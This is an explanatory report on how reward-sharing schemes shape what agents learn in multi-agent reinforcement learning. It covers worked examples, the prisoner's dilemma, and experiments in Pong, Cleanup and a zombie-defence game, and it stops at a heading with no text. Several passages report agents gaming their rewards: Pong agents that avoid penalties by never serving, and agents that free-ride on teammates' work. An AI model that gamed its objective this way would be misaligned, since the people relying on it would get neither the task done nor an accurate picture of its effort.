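# How reward sharing changes what agents learn in multi-agent reinforcement learning

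## Reward allocation: terms and a worked example

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may steer robots, play a video game or run the stages of a simulated supply chain. In some work from 2026, they are language models that work on one problem together. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, a number that measures how well things are going.

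In a multi-agent system, unlike a single-agent one, the designer has to choose who gets the reward. It can go to the agent that earned it, to the whole group, or only to the agent that finishes first. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that changing the reward function in the same environment can produce anything from intense competition to full cooperation.

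### From one agent to a Markov game

In the single-agent case, an agent observes the state of its environment, such as its own position and the location of food, and picks an action. Its policy gives the probability of picking each available action in every state. After the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state and yields a reward. A learning algorithm uses that reward to change the policy, and the loop starts again. Early in training, the policy is often random.

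The agent does not simply chase the next reward. It learns to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

return = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead is worth 8.1 now, so an agent may rationally pass up an immediate reward of 5 to reach it.

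The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of n agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function and a reward function for each agent. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state, earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next.

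Unlike a lone agent, an agent in a Markov game receives rewards that depend on what other learning agents do, so its best policy can change as they learn. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper is the best reply to an opponent that always plays rock, but only until the opponent's policy changes. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. It occurs under every reward allocation.

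### The allocation scheme

The definition of a Markov game includes one reward function per agent but does not specify how those functions are produced. This section therefore distinguishes two rewards for each agent. The environment reward e_i is what the environment yields for agent i's own actions. The training reward r_i is the number that the agent's learning algorithm receives. An allocation scheme maps the environment rewards e = (e_1, …, e_n) to the training rewards r = (r_1, …, r_n).

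The literature has no settled name for reward allocation. Song, Wojcicki and colleagues (2019) use "reward scheme" in *Arena*, a toolkit with 35 multi-agent games, and trace the term to Tampuu and colleagues' 2017 study of the video game Pong. Most software also doesn't separate reward allocation from the game itself. Maisonhaute and colleagues examined five widely used toolkits and found that the environment's own code computes the rewards, so a researcher who wants to test a shared reward usually has to modify or wrap each environment separately. They propose computing rewards in a separate phase, after the environment has reacted to the agents' actions. Pant and Yu (2026) build a similar separation into *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a benchmark of twenty environments in which the user can switch the reward layer while the rules and payoffs stay fixed. This design suits the question of this report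 because any difference in learned behaviour then comes from the allocation, not from a change in the game.

The simplest allocation schemes are linear. They have the form

r = We

where W is a square table of weights and w_ij is the share of agent j's environment reward that reaches agent i. Row i shows what agent i receives from everybody, itself included. Column j shows where agent j's reward goes. If every column sums to 1, each unit of reward ends up somewhere exactly once and the group's total stays as it was.

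(A warning for anyone who goes to the sources. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, and *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) both index their weights from giver to receiver, so there the rows sum to 1. Such a table needs flipping about its diagonal before it can serve as W.)

Much of the research on partial sharing uses a linear family with a single parameter, the own-weight α:

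r_i = α e_i + (1 − α) × (average of the others' e)

At α = 1, the second term disappears and each agent receives only its own environment reward, which is individual reward. At α = 1/n, the remaining weight, 1 − 1/n, is split evenly among the other n − 1 agents, so each gets a weight of (1 − 1/n)/(n − 1) = 1/n. Every agent's reward then has the same weight, and each agent receives an equal share of the total.

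The total reward is the same for every value of α. When agent j earns one unit of reward, it keeps α and each of the other n − 1 agents receives (1 − α)/(n − 1), so the shares add up to α + (1 − α) = 1. Willis and colleagues call this arrangement reward exchange and think of it as a contract that the agents sign before play begins. They write s instead of α.

### Two agents that collect 6 and 2

Suppose agents A and B gather items worth 1 each. By the end of an episode, A has collected 6 and B has collected 2, so e = (6, 2). Five common allocation schemes each turn this into a different pair of training rewards.

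| Allocation scheme | A receives | B receives | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Equal split | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Full payment to each | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Winner-takes-all reward | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Relative reward | 4 | −4 | 0 |

Under full payment, every agent receives the whole group total. Under relative reward, each agent receives its own environment reward minus its rival's. With an intermediate own-weight of α = 3/4, A receives 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 and B receives 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Four of the five schemes in the table are linear. Winner-takes-all reward is the exception, because its weights depend on who is ahead. If B had collected 6 and A 2, B would have received all 8. No fixed W always gives the whole total to whichever agent is ahead.

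An agent learns more from how the payouts change when it changes its behaviour than from the payouts themselves. If B finds one more item that nobody would otherwise have collected, the result is (6, 3). If B instead takes an item that A was about to collect, the result is (5, 3).

| Allocation scheme | B's gain from finding one more item | B's gain from taking one of A's |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | +1 | +1 |
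| Equal split | +0.5 | 0 |
| Full payment to each | +1 | 0 |
| Winner-takes-all reward | 0 | 0 |
| Relative reward | +1 | +2 |

Under individual reward, B gains as much by taking an item from A as by finding one. Under either form of sharing, taking an item doesn't change B's reward. Under relative reward, taking is worth twice as much as finding because B's count rises by one and A's falls by one, which creates an incentive to act before a rival can. The zeros for winner-takes-all reward apply only to small gains that leave B behind. If B took three of A's items, making the count (3, 5), its reward would rise from 0 to 8.

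The last column of the payout table shows that total reward is 8 under individual reward, equal split and winner-takes-all reward, which differ only in how they divide it. Full payment and relative reward also change the total, and studies of "sharing" do not always separate this effect from the change in division. For instance, the integrated mode of Pant and Yu gives each agent its own payoff in full plus a weighted part of its partner's. In a simulated joint venture between Sony and Samsung, the weights are 0.86 (Sony's on Samsung's payoff) and 0.64 (Samsung's on Sony's). If Sony earned 6 and Samsung 2, their training rewards would be 7.72 and 5.84, turning 8 units of payoff into 13.56 units of reward.

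Comparing raw training rewards across schemes is therefore a mistake. In *Sharing is caring* (2026), a study of simulated supply chains, the rewards under shared penalties needed adjusting before they could be compared with the baseline, because an agent was penalized for the other agent's stockouts as well as its own. It is safe to compare schemes by environment reward, whatever rewards the agents received in training.

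### Equal split against full payment

"Shared reward" can mean (4, 4) or it can mean (8, 8). Whether the difference matters depends on where the costs fall.

If every gain and every cost (fuel, time, damage) enters the pool e before the allocation, each agent's training reward under full payment is exactly n times its reward under an equal split, at every step and in every outcome. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change how its policies rank, so the same policies are optimal under both rules.

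The training runs may still differ, because the size of the rewards can affect the size of the learning updates, and because n is constant only if the team size is fixed. *s³* (2026), a method for training teams of language models, avoids a summed reward for the second reason, since bigger teams would earn more merely for being bigger and training would weight teams by their size. It also avoids an average, on the grounds that this would reward each agent for being right itself and so encourage the agents to solve the problem separately and then argue their way to a consensus. Instead, the team earns a shared reward of 1 if at least one member reaches the correct answer, minus a shared penalty of up to 0.25, proportional to how much of its total text allowance the team used. A successful team that used half its allowance receives 0.875, whatever its size.

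In the next example, costs stay private. It is a simplified version of the public goods game in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). Four players each hold a dollar and may put it into a common fund, which doubles whatever it receives. One player's contribution therefore costs $1 and creates a benefit of $2. The contributor's own gain or loss is as follows.

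| How the benefit is paid | Contributor bears the cost alone | Group pools the cost too |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | (−1 + 2)/4 = +0.25 |
| Full payment to each | −1 + 2 = +1 | −1 + 2 = +1 |

With pooled costs, both schemes favour contributing, but the incentive is four times as large under full payment. With private costs, full payment favours contributing and an equal split discourages it. In general, if an action has a private cost c and brings a group of n agents a benefit b, the agent gains from it under full payment whenever b exceeds c, but under an equal split only if b/n exceeds c. When c lies between b/n and b, an equal split therefore tempts the agent to free ride, that is, to leave the costly work to others. This range widens as the group grows.

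Full payment looks better on these numbers, and in a simulation it often is, since reward there is only a stored number. Among separate firms or separately owned agents, somebody would have to fund the other three copies of the benefit. Willis and colleagues consider only redistribution, partly because the source of any reward added to a game is often left unspecified.

Readers cannot always tell from a published description which cell of this table an experiment belongs in. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of a well-known 2017 experiment by Lowe and colleagues in which agents spread out to cover landmarks and lose reward when they collide. The 2017 paper describes the reward for coverage as collective but does not make clear whether a collision reduces the reward of the whole team or only of the agents involved. In the released code, the penalty goes first to the agents that collided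 and then into the common pool.

### Reward shaping and credit assignment

Reward shaping is easy to confuse with allocation. Shaping, as the term is used here, adds reward for intermediate steps. An agent rewarded only for winning a match may take a very long time to win by chance, so the designer also gives it small rewards for useful actions along the way. Song and colleagues supply ready-made shaping rewards for simulated robots, including rewards for moving towards a target and for keeping a steady speed, so that the robots learn basic motor skills before they have to deal with each other. Shaping changes which events earn reward, while allocation decides who receives the reward for a given event. Not all papers keep to this distinction. *Sharing is caring* classes its shared penalties as "collaborative reward shaping", and Willis and colleagues count as shaping any reward that a designer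 adds to the game's own, including a bonus for the group's success.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which action caused a reward and, with several agents, which agent took it. If A walks away from an item just as B picks one up elsewhere, and both receive the group's reward, A's learning algorithm may reinforce its bad move. Sharing the reward makes this error more likely, but there are different ways to handle it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains all its language-model agents on one collective signal without trying to work out individual contributions. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), also on teams of language models, keeps a common reward for a correct final answer and adds a term for each agent's contribution. This term is based on Shapley values, a formula from game theory that averages how much an agent adds over all the orders in which the team could have assembled.

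The boundary is not always sharp, because such an estimate becomes part of the allocation once it enters the agent's training reward. But some credit assignment methods do not change the agent's goal. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes one that subtracts from an agent's learning signal a baseline that does not depend on that agent's own action. This makes the signal less noisy without changing the optimal policy.

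### Cooperative, competitive and mixed settings

Du and colleagues and Maisonhaute and colleagues both classify multi-agent learning by how the agents' rewards relate to one another. In a cooperative setting, all agents have the same reward function. In a competitive setting, the rewards sum to zero, according to the 2023 review, or to any constant, according to the 2026 account. These definitions are equivalent in practice, because if the agents' returns always add up to 100, subtracting an equal share of the 100 from each makes the game zero-sum without changing any agent's preferences. The mixed setting, also called general-sum or mixed-motive, covers everything else.

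In terms of e and r, "cooperative", "competitive" and "mixed" describe the training rewards, so they depend heavily on the allocation scheme. Our two collectors are in a cooperative setting under an equal split or full payment, a competitive one under relative reward, and usually a mixed one under individual reward or any own-weight strictly between 1/n and 1. The environment also matters. If the field holds exactly eight items and the agents always clear it, their individual rewards always add up to 8, so individual reward is fully competitive. Winner-takes-all reward is competitive when the prize is fixed. When the prize is whatever the group has collected, as in the example above, the agents compete for it but share an interest in making it large.

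Du and colleagues illustrate the mixed setting with football. Players who care only about winning will pass to whoever has the best chance to score. If each player also gets a bonus for every goal he scores, he may take the shot himself, although on the whole he still wants his team to win. If the opposing manager then offers a far larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, each player's best choice harms the team, and the game becomes a social dilemma.

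### Nash equilibrium and the social dilemma

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. This makes it a natural stopping point for learning, though the agents' returns there may be poor. A game can have several Nash equilibria.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a bad reward allocation. In Willis and colleagues' version, an agent that defects gains 1 for itself, and an agent that cooperates gives its partner 3. Each cell in the table shows agent A's reward, then agent B's.

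| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives A 1 more whatever B does, so it is a dominant action for A, and the same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the pair a total of 2, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

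A social dilemma generalises this. Willis and colleagues require that the group's total rises whenever an agent switches from defecting to cooperating, that each agent does better by defecting, and that everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. In a strict dilemma like the one above, an agent does better by defecting whatever the others do, while in a partial dilemma this is true only for some of the others' choices.

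Those incentives hold under individual reward, where r equals e. Under an equal split, each agent's training reward is 3 if both cooperate, 2 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Each agent now gains 1 by cooperating whatever its partner does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Relative reward strengthens the incentive to defect because it counts the other agent's reward against the agent's own. Defecting still raises the agent's environment reward by 1, and it also lowers the other agent's by 3, so the advantage of defecting grows from 1 to 4. The pair ends up with a total environment reward of 6 under the equal split and 2 under relative reward.

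An agent in a Markov game follows a policy over hundreds of steps rather than making a single choice to cooperate or defect, so it can be somewhat cooperative, for instance by harvesting slightly more than a common resource can sustain. In their 2025 paper, Willis and colleagues extend the definition to Markov games by sorting whole policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set. They require the same relations between the returns of these policies, and an agent must gain by defecting in at least one case. They use learning algorithms to find the policies, which adds a difficulty that is absent from the two-by-two table. Even if an equal split makes cooperation the best policy for every agent, the agents still have to learn it from a reward signal that no longer distinguishes the effects of one agent's actions from another's.

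## What agents learn when reward is shared

The argument that shared reward produces cooperation is that if every agent receives the same training reward, no agent can gain by harming another. As Maisonhaute and colleagues point out, an agent can then improve its own return only by improving everyone else's too.

When reward is shared, the combination of policies with the highest possible group return is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by switching policy alone. A switch can't raise the group's return, so it can't raise the agent's own return, which equals the group's or is a fixed fraction of it. This holds in any game, provided that agents pool all their losses as well as all their gains. With individual reward, the group's best outcome may not be an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each agent gains 1 by abandoning the outcome that is best for the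 pair.

Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents that gather scattered resources and receive a small penalty at every time step. With a shared reward, their best plan is to divide the field between them and finish sooner. With individual rewards, an agent may do better by first taking the resources near its partner, even if the job takes longer.

### When learning misses the best outcome

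The guarantee does not rule out other, worse equilibria, and agents that start by acting at random may end up in one of those.

Suppose two agents each choose one of four targets: a heavy crate or one of three piles of small items. The crate is worth 6, but it takes both agents to lift. An agent can take items worth 2 from any pile, whatever its partner does. Under an equal split, each agent receives the following:

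| | Partner goes to the crate | Partner goes to a pile |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes to the crate** | 3 | 1 |
| **Agent goes to a pile** | 1 | 2 |

Meeting at the crate and going to the piles are both equilibria, but each agent gets 3 at the crate and only 2 at the piles. An agent that leaves its pile to try the crate alone cuts the group's total from 4 to 2 and its own reward from 2 to 1.

Early in training, the partner picks a target at random, so it goes to the crate a quarter of the time. On average, the crate then earns an agent ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5, while a pile earns it ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 2 = 1.75. Both agents start to favour the piles, which lowers the crate's average reward further. They can settle on the second-best outcome even though they have no conflict of interest.

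Sharing does help in this example. Under shared reward, the crate is the better choice once the partner goes there more than a third of the time. Under individual reward, an agent that tries the crate alone gets nothing, so the threshold rises to two thirds.

Another option is to change the learning algorithm and leave the reward alone. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe hysteretic learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007. The agent corrects its estimate of an action's value more when the action turns out better than expected than when it turns out worse. A failure at the crate that happened only because the partner was exploring therefore lowers the estimate less.

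### Pong with an adjustable reward

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) gradually changed the reward for two agents playing Pong from competitive to cooperative and recorded what the agents learned. Pong is a video game version of table tennis with one paddle on each side of the screen.

A separate deep Q-network controlled each paddle. A deep Q-network is a neural network that takes in the screen image and estimates the discounted sum of future rewards for each available action. Each agent could move up, move down, stand still or "fire", which serves the ball. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and training corrects the estimates using the rewards the agent receives. The two networks learned independently, so each agent treated the other as part of the game.

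An agent that lost the ball always received −1. The agent that scored received ρ, which the researchers set to nine values from +1 to −1. At ρ = 1, the game is ordinary Pong, which is zero-sum. At ρ = −1, both agents receive −1 whenever either one misses the ball.

Training lasted 50 epochs of 250,000 time steps, or 12.5 million steps. The proportion of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first million steps and then stayed there. After training, each pair played ten games with 1% random actions. Tampuu and colleagues counted the paddle hits per point, the bounces off the top and bottom walls per paddle hit, and the frames that passed before the next serve.

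| ρ | Total reward per point | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Serving time (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 113.87 ± 40.30 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 ± 0.06 | 129.03 ± 38.81 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 147.69 ± 41.02 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 ± 0.07 | 275.90 ± 38.69 |
| 0 | −1 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 407.64 ± 100.79 |
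| −0.25 | −1.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 449.18 ± 99.53 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 433.39 ± 98.77 |
| −0.75 | −1.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 591.62 ± 302.15 |
| −1 | −2 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 393.34 ± 138.63 |

(The ± figures give the spread over the ten games. The same trained pair played all ten, so the figures don't tell us how different a second training run would have been.)

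As one would expect, the fully competitive pair bounced the ball off the walls at sharp angles, while the fully cooperative pair sent it straight across. A point lasted about seven hits for the competitive pair and averaged 655 for the cooperative pair. In the cooperative pair's longest rallies, both paddles sat at the top edge of the screen and the ball travelled horizontally between them. The edge is a good position because a random action can move the paddle in only one direction, and the agent moves it back on the next step.

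Rally length changed unevenly between the extremes. As ρ fell from 0.75 to 0, rallies became shorter. Even at ρ = −0.5, where both agents are penalized for every missed ball, a point lasted fewer hits than in ordinary Pong. At ρ = −0.75, the average jumped to 410 hits, with a very large spread because the agents only sometimes learned to keep the rally going indefinitely.

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) offer an explanation in the journal version, *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*. For any ρ below 0, the best possible plan is to keep the ball in play forever. But if the ball is too fast or the agents too clumsy for that, one of them will soon miss. An agent does better to score and get −0.5 than to miss and get −1, so it plays to win. Like the crate in the earlier example, the endless rally gives the highest reward, but only if the partner is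 already doing its part.

### Why the agents stopped serving

After each point, the agent that scored has to press "fire" to restart the game. This took 114 frames on average in ordinary Pong, but about 400 or more when ρ was 0 or below. An agent that never chose to serve would still do so by accident about once every 400 frames, because 1% of actions in the test games were random and "fire" was one of four possible actions.

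While the ball is out of play, neither agent gains or loses reward. Once it is in play, the point can only end with ρ for one agent and −1 for the other. If ρ is zero or negative, an agent can get at most zero by serving, and it can get zero without risk by waiting. If the two agents are equally good, each receives (ρ − 1)/2 per point on average, which is −0.5 at ρ = 0 and −1 at ρ = −1. Even when a loss is certain, discounting makes it smaller the longer the agent delays it.

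According to this formula, a point has a negative average value at every ρ below 1, yet the agents with ρ = 0.5 still served after 148 frames. The 2017 explanation is that serving can be worthwhile at particular moments, such as when the opponent is out of position. The networks also overestimated values. In ordinary Pong, the expected value for two equal players is about 0, but both networks predicted about 0.5 in most situations. Q-learning is known to overestimate values in this way, which may have made the agents more likely to serve.

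The researchers wanted the cooperative agents to keep the ball in play for as long as possible, so they penalised losing it. An agent could also avoid the penalty by never serving.

### The total reward changed too

This refusal also occurred without sharing, at ρ = 0, where the agent that missed bore the whole penalty. The schemes with ρ at or below 0 all give no positive reward.

The experiment is weaker evidence about allocation than it first appears because ρ changes both the total reward and the gap between the agents' rewards. The two rewards for a point add up to ρ − 1, so the total falls from 0 to −2 as ρ goes from 1 to −1. Over the same range, the gap between scoring and missing, ρ + 1, shrinks from 2 to 0. The gap gives each agent a reason to beat its partner. When the total is negative, both agents also have a reason to prolong the point or never start it. The long rallies at the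 cooperative end could therefore result from either change or both.

Redistributing the reward in ordinary Pong could not have produced the cooperative scheme. An equal split of +1 and −1 gives both agents 0 after every point, which leaves them nothing to learn from. The sign of the shared reward also matters. Tampuu and colleagues considered rewarding both agents whenever the ball went out, but they did not run this version because they expected no interesting behaviour. The agents would presumably have learned to miss the ball as quickly as possible, even though they would have shared reward as equally as the pair that kept the ball going for hundreds of hits.

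A cleaner experiment would keep the total reward at −2 per lost ball and vary only how it is split between the agents, from (0, −2) to (−1, −1). By the reasoning above, the agents should avoid serving under every split, so any difference in the rallies would be due to the split.

The 2017 version fixes a smaller problem in the original, where the size of the rewards also varied with ρ. The absolute values of the two rewards added up to 2 at either extreme but only 1 in the middle, so some pairs learned from a weaker signal than others. Tampuu and colleagues rescaled the rewards to make this sum equal across schemes. Agents with ρ at or below 0 still avoided serving, and very long rallies still appeared only near the cooperative end. But rescaling multiplies both agents' rewards by the same positive number, so it can't make a negative total zero.

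### More resources, less equally collected

An experiment by Maisonhaute and colleagues (2026) comes closer to isolating the allocation. Their agents choose among production sites and collect one unit of a resource at a time. A unit is worth 0, 3, 5 or 30, depending on the resource, and the valuable resources are scarce. An agent incurs a penalty of up to 1.5 for travelling. Each agent keeps its own table of estimated values for its actions, learns independently and exchanges no messages with the others.

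The researchers compared four reward rules in the same environment and ran each with ten random seeds. Under the individual rule, each agent received only its own reward. A second rule pooled all rewards and split them equally, leaving the total unchanged. A "fair" rule mixed each agent's own reward with that of the worst-off agent. The last rule, which they call logistical, penalised agents for requesting too many resources.

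Pooling gave the highest total reward and the most resources collected, but it increased inequality. One agent ended up always collecting the resource with the smallest positive value. Individual reward and the fair rule gave the lowest totals and the most even results. The logistical rule fell in between, with two agents competing for the most valuable resource while the other took the second most valuable.

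The incentives explain both effects. As with the two collectors in the previous section, an agent under individual reward receives the full value of a unit that another was about to take, so the agents crowd around the best site. Under an equal split, taking such a unit earns the agent no extra reward. It does better by fetching a unit worth 3 that would otherwise go uncollected, since the penalty for the trip is at most 1.5.

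The inequality is in the environment rewards. Pooling gives every agent the same training reward, so training does not discourage sending the same agent to the poorest site every time. This may not matter if one firm owns all the agents, but if each agent represents a separate business that keeps what it collects, one business earns less so that the group can earn more.

The fair rule's lack of effect also makes sense. Agents on individual reward already earned similar amounts, so mixing in the worst-off agent's reward changed little.

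How large the advantage of pooling was is harder to say, because Maisonhaute and colleagues report these results as curves and give no totals in the text. They intended the experiment as a demonstration of their software, and it covers one simple environment. A pooled reward is also bound to look good when the measure of success is the very total that it tells agents to maximise, as long as they manage to learn from it. (Experiments with simulated predators disagree about whether they do.)

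### Seven reward schemes in one game

The unmodified game may already give agents reasons to work together, so a baseline that does nothing to encourage cooperation is useful. *Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ševčík, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Brno University of Technology, includes such a baseline among its seven reward schemes.

In the game, two knights and two archers defend the bottom of the screen against zombies. Knights fight at close range and archers shoot from a distance. Some zombies carry shields that only knights can break. The episode ends when all four defenders are dead, when a zombie gets through, or when 900 steps have passed. Killing an ordinary zombie earns a reward of 1, killing a shielded one earns 1.5, and killing a boss earns 3. Breaking a shield earns 0.75.

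Ševčík trained agents under each scheme with five seeds. The algorithm gives a central evaluator all the agents' observations during training, while each agent acts on its own limited view. He compared the schemes by how long the team survived, since their training rewards are not comparable.

| Scheme | Change to the basic rewards | Mean episode length (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Small reward for each step alive, larger when more of the team is alive; survivors lose 2 when a teammate dies | 701.1 ± 6.0 |
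| Shared Reward | Half of each kill reward goes to the agents attacking at that moment, in equal parts | 608.8 ± 63.6 |
| Coalition | Killer keeps the full reward; nearby allies split an extra 70% | 583.3 ± 22.7 |
| Baseline | None (individual reward) | 556.3 ± 28.2 |
| Egalitarian | Penalty for unequal experience points; bonus when the agent with the fewest makes a kill | 552.8 ± 31.9 |
| Zero-Sum | Killer gains an extra 20% at the other living agents' expense | 534.4 ± 81.3 |
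| Territorial | Bonus for kills in the agent's own half of the screen; small penalty for leaving it | 431.7 ± 62.7 |

The reward schemes produced different styles of play. Survival teams put the knights in front and the archers far behind, with about 630 pixels between the centres of the two groups. Coalition teams moved as a tight cluster, with a gap of 210 pixels. Under Shared Reward, archers spent 67% of their time attacking, compared with 27% under Survival. This fits the Shared Reward rule, which rewards an agent for attacking when another agent makes a kill, whether or not its own attack hits.

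The Baseline teams also coordinated, although each agent received reward only for its own kills. Their knights usually stood in front of their archers. Archers need living knights to deal with shields, and a zombie that gets through ends the episode for everybody, so no agent can earn further kill rewards. The agents therefore have a strong common interest even when they are rewarded individually. The modest transfers in the Zero-Sum scheme did not undo it, and those teams played almost exactly like the Baseline ones.

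Ševčík concludes that the reward steers the form of coordination but does not create it from nothing. The evidence that it steers the form comes mostly from schemes that also change the total reward: Survival, Coalition, Egalitarian and Territorial all add new rewards or penalties. Only Shared Reward and Zero-Sum essentially just move reward between agents. Shared Reward teams lasted 52 steps longer than Baseline teams, and Zero-Sum teams lasted 22 steps less. With five seeds per scheme, neither difference is large compared with the variation between training runs.

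The ranking of the reward schemes also depended on the game's rules. When Ševčík let archers break shields too, Survival fell from 701 steps to 573, while Shared Reward rose to 668 and ranked first.

In another test, he paired archers from one scheme with knights from another. In 41 of 42 combinations, the mixed team didn't last as long as the average of the two original teams. The agents had learned habits that suited their own teammates. The test doesn't establish that the reward schemes caused the mismatch, though, because he didn't test mixed teams from the same scheme but different seeds, which might have clashed as well.

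All of this comes from a single game with four agents and one learning algorithm, whose settings Ševčík did not tune for each scheme.

### Does sharing teach agents to cooperate?

In one sense, agents that share a reward face a problem of coordination, not cooperation. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task*, a paper on using language models to simulate societies, that "cooperation is only interesting when defection pays" and that a shared objective removes the tension that makes cooperation difficult.

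The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section gives this objection some support. Under an equal split, an agent always gets more reward by cooperating, so it should learn to do so unconditionally, even with a partner that always defects. When this agent is paired with one trained on individual reward, the new partner defects and gets 4, while the first agent gets 0 and keeps cooperating in every later round unless it continues learning. During training, it had no reason to retaliate or make its cooperation conditional, because no partner could gain by exploiting it.

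Downes and colleagues argue this point but do not test it. In their pilot experiment, 540 language-model agents drew on a common stock, and none adopted a free-riding strategy. But the researchers acknowledge that one agent's withdrawals could not affect another's outcome, so the agents faced no dilemma. The pilot also did not train any agents. Downes and colleagues propose training agents in games with partly conflicting interests and checking whether the resulting population contains conditional cooperators, free riders and punishers in roughly the proportions found among people.

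The objection seems right if the goal is to understand human societies, because a simulation in which nobody can gain by cheating will not show much about how people deal with cheaters.

A designer who controls all the agents may want the effect that Downes and colleagues criticize. The owner of a robot fleet, for example, gains nothing from robots that can bargain with each other over credit for a delivery. Maisonhaute and colleagues say the main reason to share reward is to remove conflicting incentives. On this view, the conflict is just a side effect of rewarding agents separately, and removing it is easier than training agents to manage it.

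That reply works as long as the robots interact only with their own team. If the fleet starts sharing a loading bay with another company's robots, its owner can no longer set every robot's reward, and the fleet may meet robots that gain by pushing in.

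## Free riding and unclear credit

Sharing the reward can remove every conflict between the robots in a fleet and still leave some of them doing nothing. An idle robot may be free riding, an incentive problem in which working would lower its training reward. Or it may be a lazy agent, one that would gain training reward by working but hasn't learned to.

The literature often treats free riders and lazy agents as one problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of training methods for teams of language models, lists "free-riding / lazy agent" as a single recurring failure. But the two need different remedies, because more training may fix a lazy agent, whereas it only makes a free rider better at avoiding work. To tell them apart, one can give the idle agent a hard-working policy, keep the other agents unchanged, and see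 whether that agent's training reward goes up or down.

### When the worker's share is smaller than the cost

As the common-fund example showed, when n agents split the benefit equally, an agent that bears its own costs gains by working only if its share, b/n, exceeds the cost c. Suppose an effort costs c = 2 and brings the group b = 6.

| Group size | Agent's share of the benefit | Agent's cost | Net gain from working |
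|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2 | −1.4 |

Agents work in a pair but stop working in a group of four, although each effort brings the group a net gain of 4 in both cases. If all four agents work once, each ends up with 4, and if none works, each gets 0. But each agent gains 0.5 by stopping, whatever the others do. The equal split therefore creates a social dilemma, which would not exist if each agent kept the whole benefit of its own work.

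As before, the problem disappears if each agent receives the full reward, or if the group shares the penalty for working as well as the reward. In a group of four, the worker's net gain becomes 6 − 2 = 4 with full rewards and (6 − 2)/4 = 1 with a shared penalty.

It is easy to create a private cost by accident, for instance by sharing the reward for deliveries but charging each robot for its own battery use. (The same check is worth making for simulated predators that share a kill.)

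### Six agents and a dirty river

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, studied a game called Cleanup, in which both problems can appear. Six agents live between a river and an orchard. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats, but apples grow only while the river is fairly clean, and cleaning it earns nothing. The researchers divided the agents into teams of different sizes and split each team's reward equally among its members. They ran each arrangement eight times.

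With individual reward, the agents free-rode. In a typical run, five of them left the cleaning to the sixth, and few apples grew.

When all six agents formed one team, they had no reason to free ride. A cleaner loses only the apples it could have picked in the meantime, and the team shares that loss. This team did much better than the six individuals, but not as well as three teams of two or two teams of three. Four of its agents usually cleaned and only two picked, while with the smaller teams the six agents tended towards two cleaners and four pickers.

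The single team had the best incentives of the four arrangements, but it collected fewer apples than the smaller teams did. The smaller teams still had some reason to exploit each other, and with three teams of two, one team left the cleaning to the other two.

In the same study, incentives also failed to predict behaviour in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Thirty agents formed five teams of six, and each agent could see its current partner's team. Cooperating lowered an agent's own reward by 1 and gave its partner a benefit. Agents soon learned to cooperate with teammates, as expected when teammates pool their rewards. They also learned to cooperate with outsiders when the benefit was 5, but not when it was 2, even though cooperating with outsiders lowered their team's reward in that round in both cases. Radke and colleagues compare this cooperation to reciprocity between human groups, but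 the experiment doesn't establish why it happened.

### How other agents' rewards hide a contribution

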